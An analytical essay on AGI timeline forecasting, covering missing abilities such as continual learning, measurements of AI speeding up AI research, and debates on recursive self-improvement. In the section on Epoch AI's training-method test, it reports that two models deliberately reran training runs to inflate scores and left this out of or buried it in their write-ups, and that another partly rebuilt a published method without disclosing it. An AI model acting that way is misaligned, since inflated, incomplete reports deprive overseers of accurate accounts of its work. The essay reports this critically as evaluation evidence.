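### Forecasts that named a missing ability

A forecast tied to a requirement should change when the requirement looks closer to being met, and Chollet's is the clearest example. Voss recalls him arguing in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. His main complaint was that these models could not adapt to anything new. In 2025, after models that reason before answering had begun to do well on his puzzles, he shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, which implied a date around 2030. The near-perfect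 scores on ARC Prize's games in autumn 2026 are further evidence that models are getting better at adapting, so his five-year estimate now looks less bold than it did.

Marcus and Brundage set up a more formal test of their disagreement by betting on ten tasks. Marcus bet that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of them by the end of 2027. Some of the tasks require understanding, such as following a new film or novel. Others require reliable professional work, such as writing accurate biographies, legal briefs without invented cases, and 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. Two more are learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and converting written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The other three are writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery.

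With a year left, the results are mixed. Astra's success on unfamiliar games is good evidence that AI can do the video-game task, though ARC Prize's games are much simpler than most commercial ones. OpenAI also said that Astra formalised another model's proposed proof about fluid flow, but the proof-checking task requires doing this for arbitrary proofs. The film task looks harder, because Astra answered fewer than half of the social questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* correctly, and those were only about images and short clips.

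The bet's scoring matters as much as the tasks. AI can fail only two of the ten, and three require prize-level work, so even if it completes the other seven, it must also succeed at one of those three, which hardly any human could do. Marcus could therefore win because no model produced prize-level work, and that wouldn't show that models lack common sense or an understanding of causes.

Hassabis's list is shorter and more useful for this purpose. In early 2026 he named three things that current systems lacked: continual learning, planning over long periods, and consistency, since a model that wins medals in mathematics can still get an elementary problem wrong. By December there was partial progress on continual learning. Models could improve at an unfamiliar board game by using their notes, though Hassabis's complaint was about frozen weights. *Humanity's First Exam* shows lapses that suggest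 consistency was still a problem. Long-term planning is the hardest of the three to check, because a test of planning over years takes years to run.

Marcus and Brundage's tasks will have a result on a known date, but Hassabis's list could remain "partly met" indefinitely because he didn't say how much continual learning would be enough. A forecaster who uses his list has to add the thresholds, and most of the disagreement will then be about those.

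Broader track records suggest that recent forecasts of AI progress have been too slow more often than too fast. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most. AI experts were more accurate but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen months.

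Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Both groups could predict benchmark scores a year ahead. They disagreed about whether high scores would be followed by AI that can do whole jobs, and a year of scores can't resolve that disagreement or establish which requirements are real.

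### Forecasting an ability that nobody has measured

When an ability has been measured over time, a forecaster can extend the trend to the required level. The best-known example is the *time horizon* measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model can complete with a given success rate. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, used it to predict when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

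The forecaster still has to choose the required level. Daniel Kokotajlo first assumed that this milestone required an 80% time horizon of three years, but in early 2026 he lowered that to one year because a new model had impressed him. Dividing the requirement by three removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that brings the date forward by roughly six months, even if AI improves no faster. His median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in that update. The full model is more complicated than this calculation, and he also changed his estimate of the doubling time, but the lower requirement could plausibly account for a third of the shift.

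By August the same group had become less happy with the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear what time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. If programmers do something that no isolated task tests, such as learning a company's code over several years, the measured time horizon could rise forever without AI reaching the milestone. The group now prefers to estimate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies and extend that trend instead. This is closer to what they want to predict but harder to measure.

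Even a good trend doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Because there was a trend to check the forecast against, everyone could see within three weeks that it was probably too low.

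There is no such line for learning a job over a year, or planning over several. Past cases offer some guidance. Programs mastered Winograd schemas within about three years of doing badly in the 2016 competition, and ARC Prize's games within eight months of their release. But people had already turned these abilities into tests with quick, clear scoring, which also makes an ability easy to train. These cases are probably a poor guide to abilities like an editor's judgement, and they don't show that programs will master every missing ability within a year or two.

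An ability with no measured trend can be forecast only very roughly. In December 2025, Patel guessed that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. That range seems about as precise as the evidence allows, and the board-game results have already made its near end look more likely. A single-year forecast is mostly a hunch. Building a test would help more than refining the hunch, because a few months of scores would show whether there was any progress to extrapolate.

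The definition of general AI matters more when the forecast date is closer. In 2020 the Metaculus median for general AI was about 2070, according to Sarma and colleagues. A definition that added three years to a wait of half a century made little practical difference. In December 2026, the median for weakly general AI is nine months away and the median for general AI is nearly four years away, so someone planning a career or drafting a law has about five times as long under the second definition as under the first.

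## Whether a missing ability still means a long wait

If AGI needs an ability that today's systems lack, that puts AGI decades away only if the ability will take decades to develop. People who think AGI is decades away often argue from a missing ability, and most estimate the wait from past progress. For example, researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting for more than 35 years, so it would be no surprise if solving it took another ten. This assumes that people will keep doing the research at roughly the same rate. If AI systems that lack the ability can do much of the research needed to develop it, the wait could be far shorter.

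This objection has a weakness too, because the research may itself require the missing ability. Over years of failed experiments, a good AI researcher learns which results to distrust and which ideas deserve a week of computing time. That is continual learning, which language models are supposed to be bad at. If good research requires it, AI can't develop continual learning until it already has it, and the inference from a missing ability to a long wait looks much stronger.

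### Why Patel changed his mind

Patel still thinks that models lack basic learning abilities. In late November 2026 he called GPT-6 a narrow intelligence, which can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". But he now expects this limitation to end sooner. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 was plausible.

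He connects the two views by treating AI research as a narrow skill with general consequences. Once AI is very good at AI research, he thinks, it could make as much progress in a year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. The remaining weaknesses would then disappear much as GPT-3's did.

Patel came to believe that this could happen soon because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best, where answers are easy to check and persistence and wide reading help.

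One of his examples is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all LLMs, published in 2017. Its main component, attention, lets a network draw on any earlier part of a text when it processes the next part. Many researchers already knew that attention made training easier to run in parallel and carried information across long passages. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic has told Patel how someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a system that could keep trying combinations indefinitely might find many more such ideas. But the right combination is easier to see in hindsight, and the example doesn't show how many equally promising combinations in 2015 would have failed.

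The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that AI's progress in mathematics is lopsided. It can prove things, but he sees very little evidence that it can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He also thinks mathematicians and AI companies have opposite priorities. Mathematicians want to understand, so inventing group theory mattered more than settling most individual conjectures, whereas AI companies want cheaper training and smarter models and are willing to use methods that nobody understands.

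Patel is right that deep learning has come far with little theory, but Ord's point could still apply to the missing abilities. "Forget less over this series of tasks" is a well-posed problem, and Lampinen suspects that continual learning researchers spent years on the wrong problems, including ones like this. A machine that was excellent at well-posed problems might have solved it much sooner without bringing anyone closer to an AI bookkeeper.

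In a related objection on X, Cindy Wu said that choosing what to measure is most of the work, because someone has to turn a vague aim into a target that a system can't reach by cheating. Patel answered that researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. They could even test whether a model trained on nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that improvements made for one task tend to help with others. His example was the transformer, which researchers designed for translation and which turned out to be good at almost everything.

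Wu also thought AI would struggle to produce the necessary training data. In reply, Patel cites a study he funded, in which a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared the data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better network designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without being experts in other fields.

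These are good answers for prediction and games, but less good for learning from a year in one job. A method meant to help a model learn from a year of work takes a year to test properly, however fast the researcher is. Automated researchers would have to improve models on shorter tests, such as the board game Earthborne Rangers, and hope that the improvement carried over to the job. It might well carry over, but forecasters already disagree about this gap between benchmarks and jobs.

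### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

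The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

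Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Doubled progress on well-specified tasks is also only indirect evidence about the missing abilities, because progress on learning a job could stay the same.

A doubling would still mean that AI is helping researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. With some invented numbers for the first step, the calculation goes like this:

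1. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because better methods use that power more efficiently. Suppose the two together used to be worth three doublings of computing power a year, one from more power and two from better methods. Progress at twice that rate is six doublings. If more power still supplies only one, better methods have to supply five, which is 2.5 times as many as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
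2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power doesn't change, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work. Going 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much work.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so keeping up the pace takes more work still. Cotra's rough guess is 10 times as much.

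Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which fits surprisingly well, but people are poor judges of how much faster they work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and thought it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers.

The second step is also disputable, because Anthropic may have given its researchers more computing power as well. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do so, since faster researchers have more ideas to test. In his formula, progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45. Tripling the rate of progress through labour alone would take more than seven times as much labour, but only three times as much if computing power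 for experiments also tripled. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for more computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

This affects how long the wait is, because a company can copy software far more quickly than it can build data centres. The more the speed-up depends on extra chips, the less reason there is to expect it to become self-reinforcing.

Anthropic has had trouble judging how much AI speeds up its own work. A report it published in August described a considerable speed-up, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 for one indicator in the private version of that report. By November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thought it already had.

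The laboratories have also published figures on how much of the research AI does, and Anthropic's is the more informative. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records. One copy of Claude studied how people and AI had done each kind of task, and another rated how automated the task was on a six-level scale. By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

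It would be better if something other than Claude had rated Claude. The figure also doesn't account for which tasks matter most, and a laboratory could hand over many tasks while people kept the few decisions that determine whether a project succeeds. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd has extended the trend and gets near-full automation by the end of 2027. But if companies automate the easiest tasks first, the last quarter of the work could take much longer to automate than the first.

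OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Over the summer, the tenth of its researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day each to more than $7,000. Those figures measure how much they use the agents, not how much they benefit from them. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

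### Whether AI can invent a training method

None of these figures shows whether AI could take a research project from the first idea to a working result. Epoch AI tested this directly, and the results were poor. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises them.

In the test, a model has to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and that the model had never seen. The published method was SDPO, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). SDPO is a form of the self-distillation described earlier, in which the teacher is the same model as the student, with feedback on the student's attempt added to the context.

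Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and correcting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve anything.

Both models then inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Their own records show that they did this deliberately. Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns at all. A person would therefore have to check everything, which uses up some of the time that the models save.

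The models had trouble implementing ideas as well as coming up with them. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out after the SDPO paper and were probably trained on it. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing this, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and stopped after several bad results.

Self-distillation is one of the more promising ways to move what a model has learned in a session into its weights. The two models were therefore attempting roughly the kind of research that might produce continual learning, and they were not close to succeeding.

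On the other hand, the test covers one invention, and Epoch AI picked a successful paper as the standard. Most human researchers, given the same problem and computing time, wouldn't have come up with SDPO either. The models also worked alone, while those at Anthropic have people to choose the ideas. AI can double a laboratory's pace and still be unable to run a project by itself. The inference from a missing ability to a long wait weakens well before AI can do everything, because a laboratory that moves twice as fast needs only half as long to supply the missing ability, if the speed-up extends to that kind of research.

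The result may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

### Kokotajlo, Erdil and Lambert

Few people in this debate deny that AI will speed up AI research. The disagreement is about whether that speed-up will lead to further speed-ups, and whether it will produce the abilities that current models lack.

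In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion recorded in late November, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says that AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate their research in 2027. He thinks limitations such as the large amount of data that models need will then "melt away relatively quickly". His forecast has moved much earlier since the spring, when his median for automating programming, an easier milestone, was mid 2028.

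The other guest was Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within about three years above 50%, and Erdil puts it at 10% to 20%. Both use the term for a feedback loop in which better AI finds better methods, which produce better AI, until the systems are more competent than any human expert. Erdil doubts that the loop can run far on a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. He accepts that AI could make better use of both, but doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in something like ten years of progress in six months. Tadepalli's argument about computing power, if correct, supports Erdil's view.

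Erdil's other predictions show that a late date for full automation needn't depend on a missing ability. He expects that within a year AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, an online video game store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. That would meet two of the best-known challenges from critics, yet his median date is 2040.

METR's finding surprised a lot of people. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that a doubling is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo helped write. The finding makes Kokotajlo's view more plausible than it was in the summer. But for that view to hold, the loop has to keep going after the first doubling, and METR's analysis of what might stop it is among the parts that Anthropic removed.

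In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Nathan Lambert predicts that models will be superhuman at engineering large training systems in a few years. He also thinks it reasonable to expect AI to take over pretraining research within two to three years, at least the work on architecture and data for the current class of models. Speed and cost are easy to measure, so AI can keep improving them. But he thinks this will not make the models "dramatically different in nature", and he isn't sure they will become superhuman at anything economically valuable beyond mathematics and coding.

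On this view, laboratories could automate much of their research and their models could still lack the same abilities, because the automated work only makes existing kinds of model better and cheaper. The weakness in the argument is that improving an existing kind of model sometimes produces what looks like a new kind of ability. Models rapidly got better at learning Earthborne Rangers from notes, for example, without a new kind of architecture.

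In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, says progress could stall because the areas where a model's judgment is weakest hold up the rest of the work, as does its inability to check itself well enough. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times as productive. Epoch AI's two models are a fair example, because someone had to notice that their results were inflated. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, thinks it possible but unlikely that models will keep mastering whatever people put into a benchmark without anyone ever solving continual learning.

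### Adding automated research to a forecast

In the earlier example, AGI needed three independent abilities, and the chance that all of them would arrive by a given year was 0.36. Take that as the forecast if people go on doing most of the research. Now suppose there is a 0.4 chance that AI takes over AI research early enough to matter, and a 0.8 chance that, if it does, it supplies whatever is missing by that year. The forecast becomes

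0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.536, or about 0.54.

The forecaster has not dropped any of the three requirements or become more hopeful about what human researchers can do, yet AGI has gone from unlikely to slightly more likely than not. Here is the same calculation with other numbers:

| Chance that AI takes over AI research in time | If it then has a 0.4 chance of supplying what is missing | If it then has a 0.8 chance |
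|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The forecast hardly changes in the middle column, so someone who doubts that automated research would supply the missing ability can ignore most of the argument about when AI will take over research. This is roughly Lambert's position. The date matters a great deal to someone like Kokotajlo, who thinks the missing abilities would soon follow. METR's assessment and the laboratories' figures are mostly evidence about the chance in the rows. There is much less evidence about the chance in the columns, though Epoch AI's test provides some.

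A forecaster also has to avoid counting AI's help twice. The 0.36 came partly from a 0.5 chance that continual learning would arrive in time. Anyone who chose 0.5 after seeing how fast models improved in 2026 has already included some of the speed-up from AI, since AI was helping to build those models. They should first estimate how long people would have taken without that help. This gets harder every year because fewer researchers work without AI.
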